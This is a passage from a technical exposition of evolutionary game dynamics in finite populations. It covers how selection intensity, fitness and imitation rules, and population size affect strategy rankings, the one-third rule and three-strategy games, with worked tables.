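|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 45% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 21% |
| 1 | 3 in 10 billion | 0.0002% |

In the donation game, ρ_A / ρ_B equals

exp(−β × [benefit + cost × (N − 1)])

which here is exp(−22β). The bracket is always positive, so defectors are more abundant at every intensity and in every population, and no benefit is large enough to change this. A larger benefit even makes matters slightly worse for cooperators, who never receive their own gifts. Anyone who wants to explain cooperation by changing β alone, in a well-mixed population with these two strategies, will therefore fail.

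But the same theorem is compatible with a population that cooperates almost half the time and with one that practically never does. Drift and symmetric mutation alone would produce 50% cooperation, and at β = 0.01 the game lowers this only slightly, to 45%. That figure mainly reflects the small β and should not be read as a success for cooperation. At β = 1, cooperators are so rare that the exact figure has no practical meaning.

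The exponent also grows with population size, so the level is close to one half over a smaller range of β as N increases. With 100 individuals and β = 0.01, the share of time spent in full cooperation falls from 45% to 27%, and the share spent at the payoff-dominant outcome falls from 47% to 37%. The ranking is the same in all these cases.

### Linear fitness and the loss of the ranking

The Moran process with linear fitness breaks the premise that only payoff differences count. With fitness 1 + β × payoff, the ratio of fixation probabilities is the product, over j from 1 to N − 1, of

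(1 + βπ_A) / (1 + βπ_B)

For small β this is close to exp(β(π_A − π_B)), and the process agrees with the Fermi rule. For large β the 1s hardly matter, and the expression approaches π_A / π_B.

Ratios and differences can favour different strategies. Suppose hunting a stag (A) pays 10 if the partner also hunts a stag and 1 if not, while hunting hares (B) always pays 5. A is payoff-dominant, since 10 exceeds 5, and risk-dominant, since 10 + 1 exceeds 5 + 5. With N = 20 it also meets the exact condition, by 200 to 190. The table compares the time the population spends at all-A under the two kinds of fitness, again with rare mutation.

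| β | Fermi rule or exponential fitness | Linear fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 51% |
| 1 | 99% | 24% |
| Limit of large β | 100% | 10% |

With linear fitness, the two strategies swap ranks near β = 0.13 because of how a lone player of each strategy fares. A lone stag hunter earns 4 less than the hare hunters, and a lone hare hunter earns about 4.5 less than the stag hunters, so stag hunters have the larger advantage when payoffs are compared by difference. But the lone stag hunter earns only a fifth of the others' payoff, while the lone hare hunter still earns more than half. These ratios make it much harder for stag hunting to invade than to be invaded.

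Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, worked out the general rule for a Moran process in which fitness simply equals payoff, the case in the last row of the table. They showed that in a large coordination game the population spends nearly all its time at all-A if

∫₀¹ ln[b + (a − b)x] dx > ∫₀¹ ln[d + (c − d)x] dx

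and nearly all its time at all-B if the inequality is reversed. Here x is the share of A players, and each bracket is a strategy's payoff at that share. The logarithms appear because a product of many payoff ratios turns into a sum of their logarithms, which an integral approximates when N is large. Risk dominance compares the plain averages of the same payoffs. In the stag hunt the plain averages are 5.5 and 5, in favour of A, but the averages of the logarithms are 1.56 and 1.61, in favour of B. A logarithm penalises low payoffs more than it rewards high ones, so a strategy whose payoff varies a lot with the make-up of the population is at a disadvantage. This is how Fudenberg and colleagues arrived at a conclusion that few earlier models would have suggested: a strategy can be both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant and still lose.

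They also note that adding a constant to every payoff can change the result under linear fitness, because it brings selection closer to neutral. In the stag hunt, adding 100 to all four payoffs is equivalent to using a fitness of 1 + 0.01 × payoff, and the population behaves as in the first row of the table, with A slightly ahead. Whether this sensitivity is a defect of linear fitness or a realistic feature depends on what the payoffs represent. For example, an extra 5 units of food may well matter less to animals that already have 100.

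The choice between fitness and imitation therefore matters beyond small β. At small β, smooth fitness and imitation functions are equivalent up to a rescaling of β, according to general results such as those of Huang, Chen and Wang (2018) in *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*. Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2015), in *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different*, object that modellers usually pick one kind of process without giving a reason. In their simplest example, which is not a coordination game, A always gets a payoff of 2 and B always gets 1. As β grows, a lone A mutant's chance of taking over approaches 100% under the Fermi rule, because in the limit a player never copies someone with a lower payoff. Under linear fitness it approaches only about 50%, because A players reproduce at no more than twice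 the rate of B players, and a single mutant can easily die before it reproduces.

### Three players and the shape of the copying rule

Payoffs are not additive when people interact in groups and the value of one member's action depends on what the others do, as in a boat that needs exactly two rowers. The payoff difference is then no longer linear in j, and the sum Δ(j) + Δ(N − j) varies with j.

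*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* examines a game of this kind with three players and two strategies, in a population of 100 with rare mutation. Under the Fermi rule, the strategy that is ahead at small β stays ahead at all higher values. The paper then replaces the Fermi function with (1 + erf(x))/2, where x is β times the payoff difference and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve related to the normal distribution. With this rule, the ranking reverses as β increases, even though the copying probabilities under the two functions never differ by more than two percentage points when the functions have equal slopes at zero.

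A population of four is enough to show how so small a change can have this effect. Let B players always earn 0. In a group of three, an A player earns 4.5 if exactly one of the other two uses A, and −3 otherwise. Averaging over the groups an A player could be in gives payoff differences of

Δ(1) = −3, Δ(2) = 2, Δ(3) = 2

With rare mutation, ρ_A / ρ_B is the product over these three states of the odds that a step between the two strategies favours A. Under the Fermi rule the odds are exp(βΔ(j)), so the product is exp(β × (−3 + 2 + 2)), or exp(β). This exceeds 1 at every positive β, so A ranks above B. The same reasoning covers any two-strategy game with any number of players, as long as mutation is rare, because the exponent is β times a fixed sum.

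With the error function, the logarithm of the odds is proportional to βΔ while βΔ is small, so the three differences count as −3, 2 and 2, as before, and A is ahead. When βΔ is large, the logarithm grows roughly as the square of βΔ. The differences then count as −9, 4 and 4, which add up to −1, so B is ahead.

| β | Time at all-A, Fermi rule | Time at all-A, error function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 56% |
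| 1 | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 88% | 15% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.2% |

The most important difference between the two curves is in their tails, which give the probability that someone makes the mistake of copying a role model with a much lower payoff. Both probabilities are so small that they hardly show on a plot, but when the error function gives 0.001%, a Fermi function with the same slope at zero gives about 0.1%. At strong selection, a lone mutant that starts at a disadvantage can take over only through such mistakes, so which strategy wins depends on how quickly they become rarer as the payoff loss grows.

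With additive payoffs, the shape of the curve cannot have this effect. If A meets the condition of Antal and colleagues, Δ(j) + Δ(N − j) is positive for every pair of states j and N − j, so whenever B has an advantage in one state, A has a bigger advantage in its mirror image. Any rule that gives larger differences more influence must then favour A in each pair, and so overall. In the population of four, by contrast, states 1 and 3 add up to −1 and favour B, while state 2, which is its own mirror image, favours A, so the result depends on how much weight the rule gives each.

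*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that in games with more than two players, some imitation rule can reverse the ranking even if A's advantage grows steadily as A becomes more common.

Nobody has measured copying at these extremes well enough to choose between the curves. The choice doesn't affect the ranking in games between pairs, but in group games at high β, a ranking obtained with the Fermi rule depends partly on the use of that rule.

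### The case for exponential fitness

If the conclusions depend on how payoffs are converted to fitness, a modeller needs a reason to choose one conversion over another. McAvoy and colleagues give a reason by showing that only the exponential satisfies five assumptions. Let F(u) be the fecundity, or propensity to reproduce, of an individual with payoff u. The first three assumptions are that F is never negative, never decreases as the payoff rises, and is continuous. The fourth is that the selection intensity β multiplies the payoff before F converts it. The fifth is that adding the same amount K to the payoff of everyone competing to reproduce does not change any competitor's chance of winning.

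Most of the work is done by this last assumption, and the proof is short. With two competitors, it requires

F(u₁ + K) / F(u₂ + K) = F(u₁) / F(u₂)

for all payoffs and all K. Setting u₂ = 0 gives

F(u₁ + K) = F(u₁) × F(K) / F(0)

F therefore turns sums into products, up to a constant factor. The only continuous functions that do this are exponentials. Since F never decreases, the coefficient in its exponent cannot be negative, and we can include it in β. A constant factor in front of F would cancel when individuals compete, so fecundity is exp(β × payoff).

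Wu and colleagues arrive at the exponential from a different starting point. They ask when a fitness-based process and an imitation process give the same fixation probability in every game and at every β. Let f convert β × payoff into fitness, and let g convert β × payoff difference into a copying probability. If the payoffs of A and B do not depend on the make-up of the population, the ratio γ of losses to gains is the same in every state. The fixation probability then falls steadily as γ rises, so two processes can have the same ρ_A only if they have the same γ. That requires

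f(x) / f(y) = g(x − y) / g(y − x)

for all x and y. The right-hand side depends only on the difference between x and y, so the left-hand side must as well, and f has to be exponential. For the imitation rule it follows that g(x) / g(−x) is also exponential. If the probabilities of copying in the two directions add up to 1, g must be the Fermi function. Without that restriction, g can be the Fermi function multiplied by a factor that is the same for gains and losses, as when people skip half of all comparisons. Such a factor changes how fast the population moves but not where it ends up.

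Linear fitness also has a matching imitation rule, but this rule depends on both payoffs, not just the difference between them. The probability of copying is the role model's share of the pair's combined fitness, as in the rule described earlier for networks. The same construction gives a matching rule for any positive, increasing fitness function.

Even the matched processes are not identical. *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?* (Wu, Bauer and colleagues, 2014), which gives an earlier version of the argument, shows that no fitness-based process and imitation process can have the same expected change per step in every game and every state. In the fitness-based process, that change depends on the population's average fitness, which varies with its make-up. This dependence affects only the waiting times when mutation is rare, but can also alter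 the abundances when mutation is frequent. Even then, the theorem of Antal and colleagues guarantees that both processes rank the two strategies in the same order.

This argument supports the invariance of the ranking less than it may seem to, because assuming that a shared baseline makes no difference is very close to assuming that only payoff differences count. It therefore shows what follows from that premise but is not independent evidence for it. McAvoy and colleagues say that the assumption about the baseline need not hold in every population. Fecundity might be zero below some minimum payoff, as for animals that need a certain amount of food to breed at all, or each extra unit of payoff might add less than the one before. They defend ignoring the baseline mainly when two strategies differ in a single trait and the individuals are otherwise identical. More broadly, they recommend that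 modellers who use another conversion derive it from assumptions about how individuals compete, as they did for the exponential.

The argument also does not determine the imitation rule. A rule based on the error function differs from the Fermi rule, but it too depends only on payoff differences, so adding the same baseline to every payoff does not change it. The five assumptions lead to the exponential because they describe competitors who win in proportion to their fecundity, and people comparing payoffs need not behave that way. In pairwise games with two strategies, any rule based on payoff differences gives the same ranking. In larger groups the choice of rule can affect the ranking, which allows the reversal in the three-player game.

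## Results derived for weak selection and how far they carry

In a pairwise game under the Fermi rule, β never changes which of two strategies is more abundant, but it can change whether a lone mutant's fixation probability exceeds the neutral benchmark, as in the worked example. Most general results about the benchmark assume weak selection, where the fixation probability is approximately linear in β. The slope gives a simple rule for coordination games, and the rule's derivation shows when it fails.

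### From the fixation formula to the one-third rule

Under the Fermi rule, ρ_A is 1 divided by the sum 1 + exp(−βS(1)) + … + exp(−βS(N − 1)), where S(k) is again the running total of the payoff differences Δ(1) to Δ(k). If βS(k) is small, exp(−βS(k)) is close to 1 − βS(k), and the whole sum is close to N − β[S(1) + … + S(N − 1)]. For small y, 1/(N − y) is close to 1/N + y/N², so

ρ_A ≈ 1/N + (β/N²) × [S(1) + … + S(N − 1)]

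The difference Δ(1) appears in all N − 1 of these sums, Δ(2) in N − 2 of them, and Δ(N − 1) only in the last. The bracket therefore equals

(N − 1)Δ(1) + (N − 2)Δ(2) + … + Δ(N − 1)

so payoffs matter most while A is rare. Inserting the payoffs of the game gives

ρ_A ≈ 1/N + β × [N(a + 2b − c − 2d) − (2a + b + c − 4d)] / (6N)

In a large population the second group of payoffs hardly matters, and the slope is close to (a + 2b − c − 2d)/6. The mutant then beats the benchmark if

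a + 2b > c + 2d

Dividing both sides by three turns this into a comparison of payoffs in a population that is one-third A. In a coordination game, A earns less than B when its share is below

x* = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d)

and more when its share is above it. This share is an unstable equilibrium, because selection pushes the population away from it on both sides. A has the higher payoff at a share of one third exactly when x* is below one third. Nowak and colleagues discovered this one-third rule in 2004. In the worked example x* is 1/5, so weak selection favours A.

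The one third comes from the weights N − j. When payoffs don't matter, a population that starts with a single A player passes through the state with j A players 2(N − j)/N times on average before one strategy disappears. Averaged over these visits, the share of A is about one third, so a typical individual meets B players twice as often as A players. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) credits this explanation to a 2007 paper by Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak. Comparing ρ_A with ρ_B gives every state the same weight, so the average share of A is one half and the condition is risk dominance. A strategy with x* between one third and one half is therefore more abundant than its rival in a large population, although weak selection lowers its chance of taking over from a single mutant.

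### Why a small β may not be small enough

The straight-line approximation requires Nβ to be small, not just β, because S(k) sums up to N − 1 payoff differences. The table shows fixation probabilities, as multiples of the benchmark 1/N, for the worked example (a = 5, b = 1, c = 1, d = 2) with β = 0.01 and different population sizes.

| N | Nβ | Straight-line approximation | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
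| 20 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.3 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 34 | 0.0004 |

At this β, the odds in any comparison between an A player and a B player are at most 51 to 49. But in a population of 10,000, A has to grow from one player to about 2,000 against this slight bias before it earns as much as B. Its chance of taking over is about 2,500 times lower than the benchmark, whereas the straight-line approximation gives 34 times the benchmark.

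In large populations, A drops below the benchmark in this game once Nβ exceeds about 12. That is a β of about 0.012 with 1,000 individuals and 0.000012 with a million.

The same calculation shows how the one-third rule changes as selection gets stronger. In a large population, whether A beats the benchmark depends only on x* and the product Nβ(a − b − c + d). The next table gives the highest x* at which A still beats the benchmark.

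| Nβ(a − b − c + d) | Highest x* at which A beats the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 7% |

*Fixation in large populations* (2014) also treats one third as the limiting value when random variation is very large, and concludes that the rule is not universal.

The rule also assumes a constant population size. In that case, for small β, ρ_A rises with β if x* is below one third and falls if x* is above it. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) reports simulations of growing populations in which the rule fails, because a mutant's chance of taking over can rise with β even if x* is one third or more.

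### Why the mutant loses its advantage

To take over, a mutant strategy in a coordination game must first spread until it no longer earns less than B, and then spread to the rest of the population. In the worked example with N = 20, it stops earning less than B once five players use it. A lone mutant's strategy reaches five players with probability 20% at β = 0, 17% at β = 0.1 and 4% at β = 1. From five players, it takes over with probability 25%, 39% and 58% at the same values of β.

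At low β, the improvement in the second stage outweighs the loss in the first, because both effects are roughly proportional to β and A earns more than B over a much longer stretch than it earns less. But as β increases, A's chance of reaching five players falls towards zero, exponentially at high β, while its chance of winning from there cannot rise above 100%. So the first stage eventually determines the result, however large A's later advantage is. A higher payoff for coordinating on A can help by shortening the first stage, but a lone mutant still starts at a disadvantage as long as b is less than d.

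*Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* notes that under strong selection, the stability criterion for a large finite population becomes the one for an infinite population, where a strategy is stable if rare mutants earn less than it does. Under weak selection, a resident strategy can meet this criterion and still be vulnerable to replacement. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* reports that at every finite population size, there are biologically sensible cases in which selection opposes a mutant's invasion but favours its fixation. One example is the coordination mutant with x* below one third, which tends to decline while rare but takes over more often than a neutral mutant would.

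### The order of limits

Theorists often want results for small β and large N together, but Sample and Allen showed that the order of the two limits can change whether a mutant beats the benchmark. If β becomes small first, a result must hold in every sufficiently large population for all β below some threshold, which may shrink as the population grows. If N becomes large first, the result must hold at every sufficiently small β in all populations above some size. In the worked example, the threshold for β is about 12/N, so the two orders give different answers.

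For a mutant with a constant relative fitness of 1 + s, where s is small and positive, the fixation probability depends on which limit is taken first. It is about 1/N + s/2 if s becomes small first, and about s if N becomes large first. In both cases, the mutant's fixation probability exceeds the benchmark exactly when s is positive.

In a game, the order of the limits can change the condition for A to beat the benchmark. When N becomes large first, Sample and Allen find that ρ_A is about β(b − d) if b > d and a + b > c + d. If b > d and the two sums are equal, it is half as large. Otherwise it is negligible compared with β. In a very large population, the mutant's descendants either die out while they are rare or become numerous enough that chance is unlikely to eliminate them. While they are rare, almost everyone they meet uses B, so their early survival depends on b and d. The payoffs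 a and c affect only whether A can go on to win. In a coordination game b is less than d, so a lone A mutant never beats the benchmark in this limit, and the one-third rule has no counterpart.

Risk dominance determines the comparison of A with B in both orders, apart from ties, because the comparison weights all payoff differences equally at any population size.

Sample and Allen suggest that other ways of combining the limits should give results between these two extremes. The table of x* values fits this suggestion because the cutoff settles between zero and one third if N grows while Nβ stays fixed.

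A reader therefore can't tell from the phrase "weak selection" which regime a model is in. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, study games whose payoffs fluctuate randomly for everyone at once. They assume that β is small but much larger than 1/√N, so that they can neglect the randomness of who copies whom. Several of their simulations use β = 0.1 and 10,000 individuals, so Nβ is 1,000. The one-third rule instead requires a population in which this randomness dominates.

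### Agreement between copying rules

Results for weak selection are popular partly because they hardly depend on the copying rule. Suppose a player copies with probability g(β × payoff difference), where g is any smooth, increasing function. The ratio of losses to gains is

γ = g(−βΔ) / g(βΔ)

If Δ changes sign, this ratio turns into its inverse, and its logarithm changes sign. The expansion of the logarithm therefore has no squared term:

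ln γ = −κβΔ + terms in (βΔ)³ and higher, with κ = 2g′(0)/g(0)

For the Fermi rule, κ is 1 and the higher terms are all zero. Any other rule with a positive κ gives the same fixation probability as a Fermi rule with intensity κβ, through second order in β. Wu and colleagues showed this in *Universality of weak selection* by calculating the coefficients for an arbitrary g.

The error-function rule from the previous section, for instance, has a κ of 2.26, so at low β it acts like a Fermi rule with 2.26 times the intensity. In the rule 1/(1 + exp(α − βΔ)), a positive α makes players reluctant to switch. With α = 3, a player copies someone with the same payoff only 5% of the time, but κ is 1.9. Payoffs therefore have nearly twice as much influence on which strategy wins as under the Fermi rule, because a given payoff difference changes a small copying probability by a larger proportion.

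Moran processes agree less closely. If f converts β × payoff into fitness and f(0) = 1, then

ln γ ≈ −f′(0)βΔ − [f″(0) − f′(0)²] × β²(π_A² − π_B²)/2

Rescaling β can match the first term for any two fitness functions with positive slopes at zero. The second term depends on the curvature of f and the level of the payoffs, and it disappears for exponential fitness but not for linear fitness. Wu and colleagues therefore find that Moran processes with different fitness functions generally agree only to first order. This is enough for the one-third rule, which depends only on the sign of the first-order term. For conditional fixation times, even imitation rules agree only to first order after rescaling.

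The one-third rule extends beyond processes that change one individual at a time. Wu and colleagues credit Lessard and Ladret with proving it for a large class of population-genetic models in which the types do not differ too much in reproductive success. This class includes the Wright–Fisher process, which replaces a whole generation at once. Others have generalised the rule to games with more than two players.

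The agreement holds only if copying responds to small payoff differences. Wu and colleagues construct an exception with the rule 1/(1 + exp(−(βΔ)³)), which is flat where the payoff difference is zero. Its terms in β and β² vanish, so the sign of the β³ term determines whether weak selection favours the mutant. That term weights the cubes of the payoff differences by N − j, and in a large population it changes sign at an x* of about 0.38. A mutant with x* = 0.35 is therefore favoured under the cubic rule but not under the Fermi rule, however weak selection is. Cubing gives more influence to the largest payoff differences, which in this game are A's advantages when A is common. Huang and colleagues also identify fitness and imitation functions that reverse the one-third rule.

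If players never copy anyone who earns less, there is no weak-selection limit. Copying changes from impossible to possible where the payoffs are equal, however small the intensity of selection β is, so reducing β does not bring the process closer to random drift.

Smooth rules agree near β = 0 because any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough interval. The modeller's choice among them therefore matters little there, provided the rule has a nonzero slope at zero. This agreement is not evidence that the choice matters little at higher β.

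### For and against assuming weak selection

Theorists assume weak selection partly because many models would otherwise be too hard to solve. On an arbitrary network, for instance, the future depends on where the A players are as well as how many there are. Sample and Allen cite a proof by Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues that calculating fixation probabilities on arbitrary networks without weak selection is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. With weak selection, theorists can first work out how the population drifts when payoffs don't matter, then add the game as a small correction. This often gives a formula that shows how each feature of the population affects the result.

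There are also empirical reasons to assume weak selection. Population geneticists widely accept that most mutations have small effects on reproductive success, and a single game may be one of many influences on how well someone does. Wu and colleagues also say that experiments on human imitation are compatible with some aspects of weak selection. But these reasons support a small effect per comparison, whereas the one-third rule requires a small Nβ, the selection intensity multiplied by the population size. An influence that accounts for 1% of success may therefore be negligible in a group of 20 but decisive in a population of 10,000.

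Selection can also be strong in nature. McAvoy and colleagues give the example of the peppered moth in England, whose dark form spread after industrial soot made the light form easy for predators to see. They also cite beech trees and wild birds, in which rapid warming has increased selection on traits related to heat. A population that is usually under weak selection can therefore come under strong selection on a trait when its environment changes.

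For two strategies, the exact formula is easy to compute in a well-mixed population, so there is little reason to rely on the approximation alone. The approximation is more useful in structured populations, where exact answers are harder to get. With three or more strategies, *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that even the ranking of the strategies can change as β increases.

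### Predictions that held at higher β

In *The robustness of the weak selection approximation for the evolution of altruism* (2014), Mullon and Lehmann compared the approximation with an exact result for altruism in a population divided into small groups. Their model has infinitely many patches of N individuals each. An altruist loses a payoff of C and provides a total benefit B, shared equally among its N − 1 neighbours. Individuals produce offspring in proportion to 1 + β × payoff, and each offspring moves to another patch with probability m. At each step one adult per patch dies, and offspring compete for its place.

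Because some offspring stay, neighbours are often relatives, and an altruist's help goes disproportionately to other altruists. Under weak selection, an altruistic mutant can invade if

C/B < (1 − m) / (N + 1 − m)

With two individuals per patch and 10% migration, the benefit must be more than 3.2 times the cost. Mullon and Lehmann also derived the exact condition for patches of two at any β, with C = 1. By their formula, the benefit must exceed 3.3 times the cost at β = 0.1 and 4.1 times at β = 0.5. At β = 1 no benefit is large enough, because a mutant altruist without altruistic neighbours has no offspring.

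The approximation therefore works well at moderate β, but it can predict altruism where stronger selection would prevent it. Stronger selection makes it harder for altruism to invade because the first altruists need luck to build up a local cluster before they benefit from each other. Mullon and Lehmann conclude that the weak-selection condition is unlikely to miss circumstances in which altruism evolves.

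They also describe the approximation as excellent even under very strong selection, if migration is much stronger than selection or patches are large. This depends on how one measures the error. They use the difference between the exact and approximate thresholds for C/B, which are both close to zero when migration is frequent or patches are large. With 90% migration, patches of two and β = 0.5, the thresholds differ by only 0.013, but the benefit must exceed 29 times the cost, compared with 21 times under weak selection. This 39% increase is larger than the 29% increase with 10% migration. The approximation still correctly predicts that altruism needs a very large benefit, but it predicts the size of that benefit less accurately.

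Two other studies checked their conclusions by simulation or exact calculation. *Inclusive-fitness logic of cooperative breeding with benefits of natal philopatry* models offspring that stay in their birthplace and help to raise young. Its conclusions, derived under weak selection, also held in simulations where selection was not weak. Wang and colleagues calculated the exact equilibria of one coordination game with fluctuating payoffs over a wide range of β. The number of mixed equilibria did not change, and their positions moved only slightly. Across many games, the overall pattern of outcomes also remained similar under strong selection.

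These checks test predictions other than the one-third rule. Wang and colleagues study populations so large that chance in copying has little effect, and Mullon and Lehmann ask whether a mutant can spread across infinitely many patches. Neither prediction involves a single mutant's descendants taking over an entire finite population, the process in which small biases accumulate as Nβ grows.

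## Three or more strategies: how rankings change

When a pairwise game has only two strategies, they keep the same order of abundance at every β under the Fermi rule. If a third strategy is added, the same two can swap places as β rises. This happens because the population can now also move between them through the third, and β affects some of these routes more than others.

### Building the rare-mutation chain

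The usual model again assumes that mutation is rare, so the population almost always has only one strategy and never more than two. With strategies A, B and C, the model needs just three states: all-A, all-B and all-C.

The fixation probability ρ(B→A) is the probability that a single A mutant takes over a population of B players. Three strategies have six such probabilities, and each comes from the two-strategy formula because the third strategy is absent during a takeover. If mutants of every kind are equally common, the chance of moving from all-B to all-A is proportional to ρ(B→A), with the same factor for every pair.

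In the long run the population must leave all-A as often as it enters it. If x_A, x_B and x_C are the shares of time spent in the three states, then

x_A × [ρ(A→B) + ρ(A→C)] = x_B × ρ(B→A) + x_C × ρ(C→A)

and similarly for the other two states. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014), in *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs*, write out the solution. The weight of all-A is

ρ(B→A)ρ(C→A) + ρ(C→B)ρ(B→A) + ρ(B→C)ρ(C→A)

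Each product describes one way for B and C to both lead to A: both directly, C by way of B, or B by way of C. Swapping letters gives the weights of B and C, and dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the share of time spent in each state. These shares are the stationary distribution, and when mutation is rare they equal the abundances.

For example, the ranking can change in a zero-sum game among 20 players with strategies A, B and C. B wins 0.1 from A and 0.5 from C, A wins 2 from C, and players with the same strategy get nothing from each other. When only two strategies are present, the payoff difference between them is the same whatever their frequencies, so the exact formula for a constant difference applies.

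| β | Time at all-A | Time at all-B | Time at all-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 53% | 2% |
| 1 | 12% | 88% | 0.001% |

A leads until β reaches about 0.15, and B leads above that. Yet B beats A whenever they meet, and would lead at every β if they were the only two strategies.

A's lead depends on C. At β = 0.1, a lone A mutant takes over a population of B players with probability 4.5%, while a lone B mutant takes over a population of A players with probability 5.5%. But a C mutant takes over from B with probability 2.9%, and a population of C players is then more likely to be taken over by an A mutant (19%) than by a B mutant (8%). The population can therefore move from B to A through C. As β rises, this route closes, because C's chance of taking over from B falls to 0.002% at β = 1. The ranking then depends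 only on the direct contest between A and B, which B wins.

### Weak selection adds up the margins

For small β, each fixation probability is 1/N plus a small correction proportional to β. Jeong and colleagues insert these approximations into the three weights and keep only the terms linear in β. The corrections for the two directions of a takeover can be split into their sum and their difference. The sums contribute equally to all three weights, so the order depends only on the differences, which add up to each strategy's total margin over all the others.

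The margin of A over B is the sum of the payoff differences π_A − π_B over all mixed populations of A and B. The same margin appears in the two-strategy result, where the ratio of fixation probabilities is exp(β × margin). In the game above, the margins are proportional to the stakes, so A's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to B and gives it a total of 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. B's total is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and C's is −2.5.

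For games with n strategies, Antal and colleagues turned this into a general condition in their work on games with multiple strategies. Let a_ki be the payoff of strategy k against strategy i. In a large population with rare mutation, weak selection favours k, meaning that its abundance exceeds 1/n, if

L_k = (1/n) × Σ_i (a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii) > 0

Each term in the sum is positive when k is risk-dominant against i. An equivalent condition is that k mutants are, on average, more likely to take over populations playing other strategies than other mutants are to take over a population of k players.

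With frequent mutation all strategies are present at once, and what counts is how well k does against an even mixture of all of them:

H_k = (1/n²) × Σ_i Σ_j (a_kj − a_ij) > 0

For any mutation probability μ, selection favours strategy k if L_k + NμH_k is positive, and the strategy with the largest sum is the most abundant. These results require Nβ to be much smaller than 1. When μ is close to 1, however, all strategies remain about equally common whatever the payoffs, so the ranking by average payoff holds at any β.

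Mutation can change the ranking of three strategies even when the selection intensity β stays fixed, which it can't do with two. Antal and colleagues give a game in which one strategy is the only stable outcome in an infinite population. In a finite population, raising the mutation rate alone takes the three strategies through six orderings relative to each other and to the one-third average. Simulations with 30 individuals and Nβ = 0.09 agreed closely with the formula.

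One example adds a third strategy, loners, to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperators get 10 from each other and 1 from defectors, while defectors get 11 from cooperators and 2 from each other. Loners stay out of the game, and any encounter with one gives both players 0. When mutation is rare, cooperators are the most abundant because their margin over loners is much larger than the defectors' margin. L is 8/3 for cooperators, 4/3 for defectors and −4 for loners. A conventional analysis would predict that defectors win, since they beat cooperators and do better than loners. Defectors do become the most abundant once Nμ exceeds 2.

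In a large population playing the same game, the lead that cooperators lose in this reversal is small. According to the chain, they are ahead of defectors only while Nβ is below about 0.35, and never by more than about two percentage points. The weak-selection ranking is correct, but it applies to a population in which all three strategies are still fairly common and cooperators have hardly any advantage over defectors.

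### When the ranking cannot change

The margins also identify games in which β has no effect on the order of abundance. With three strategies, this happens if the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. We can then give each strategy a score h so that the margin of one strategy over another is the difference between their scores. Abundances proportional to exp(βh) balance the moves between each pair of strategies separately, so strategies with higher scores are more abundant at every positive β. With more than three strategies, the margins must add up to zero around every loop of strategies.

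In a pairwise game the total is

(N/2) × [(a_AB − a_BA) + (a_BC − a_CB) + (a_CA − a_AC)]

The total is zero when any two players who meet receive the same payoff as each other, and also in a donation game with several levels of generosity, where each level has a fixed cost to the giver and a fixed benefit to the partner. A rank change therefore requires some cyclic element in how strategies do against each other, even if one strategy beats all the others. In the game with stakes of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, the total is −32.

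### Strong selection and the direction of each contest

*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* explains that rankings change because a strategy's rank in the weak-selection limit depends on the sum of its margins against the other strategies, whereas in the strong-selection limit the population moves towards the risk-dominant strategy in each pair, however small its margin.

Jeong and colleagues apply this to large populations in which the losing strategy in a contest never takes over. If one strategy beats both others, the population plays it all the time. If the three beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the population adopts each strategy equally often but stays longest with the one that the next strategy has the most difficulty replacing.

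Knowing which strategy is favored in each pairwise contest is not always enough to rank the strategies. In coordination games, strong selection makes takeovers rare in both directions, so the ranking can depend on how rare each one is. A strategy that is risk-dominant against both rivals can still lose if its mutants are especially unlikely to replace them and the population can leave it more easily by an indirect route.

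Checking the limits of weak and strong selection doesn't rule out a change in ranking between them. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* proves this for any strictly increasing, twice-differentiable imitation function. For any intensity β* and a large enough population, there is a three-strategy game in which all strategies are equally abundant at β = 0 and in the limit of large β, but at least two of them swap ranks at β*.

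Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes is one example. Let A win 4 from B, B win 1 from C and C win 2 from A, again with 20 players and the Fermi rule. At β = 0.01, the population spends 37% of its time at all-A and 36% at all-C, because A has the largest total margin. At β = 0.1, C has 53% and A has 31%, because B, the only strategy that beats C, wins by the smallest stake. At β = 5, a mutant that beats the resident strategy is almost certain to take over, so all three shares return to about one third. Only the product of β and payoff matters, so multiplying all the stakes by a suitable constant can make C overtake A at any other β.

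### Punishment when everyone must take part

*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* opens with a public goods game in a population of 100. Groups of five form at random, and each member can pay 1 into a common pot. The pot is tripled and divided equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of what it paid in. Cooperators contribute and defectors do not. Punishers contribute and also fine each defector in their group 1, at a cost of 0.3 per fine. Punishers rank first when selection is weak, and defectors rank first when it is moderate, with both exponential and linear fitness.

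The shares below come from applying the chain to this game with exponential fitness.

| β | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.2% | 29.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.02 | 46.2% | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| 0.05 | 42.2% | 16.1% | 41.8% |
| 0.1 | 23.1% | 5.3% | 71.6% |
| 0.2 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 96.4% |

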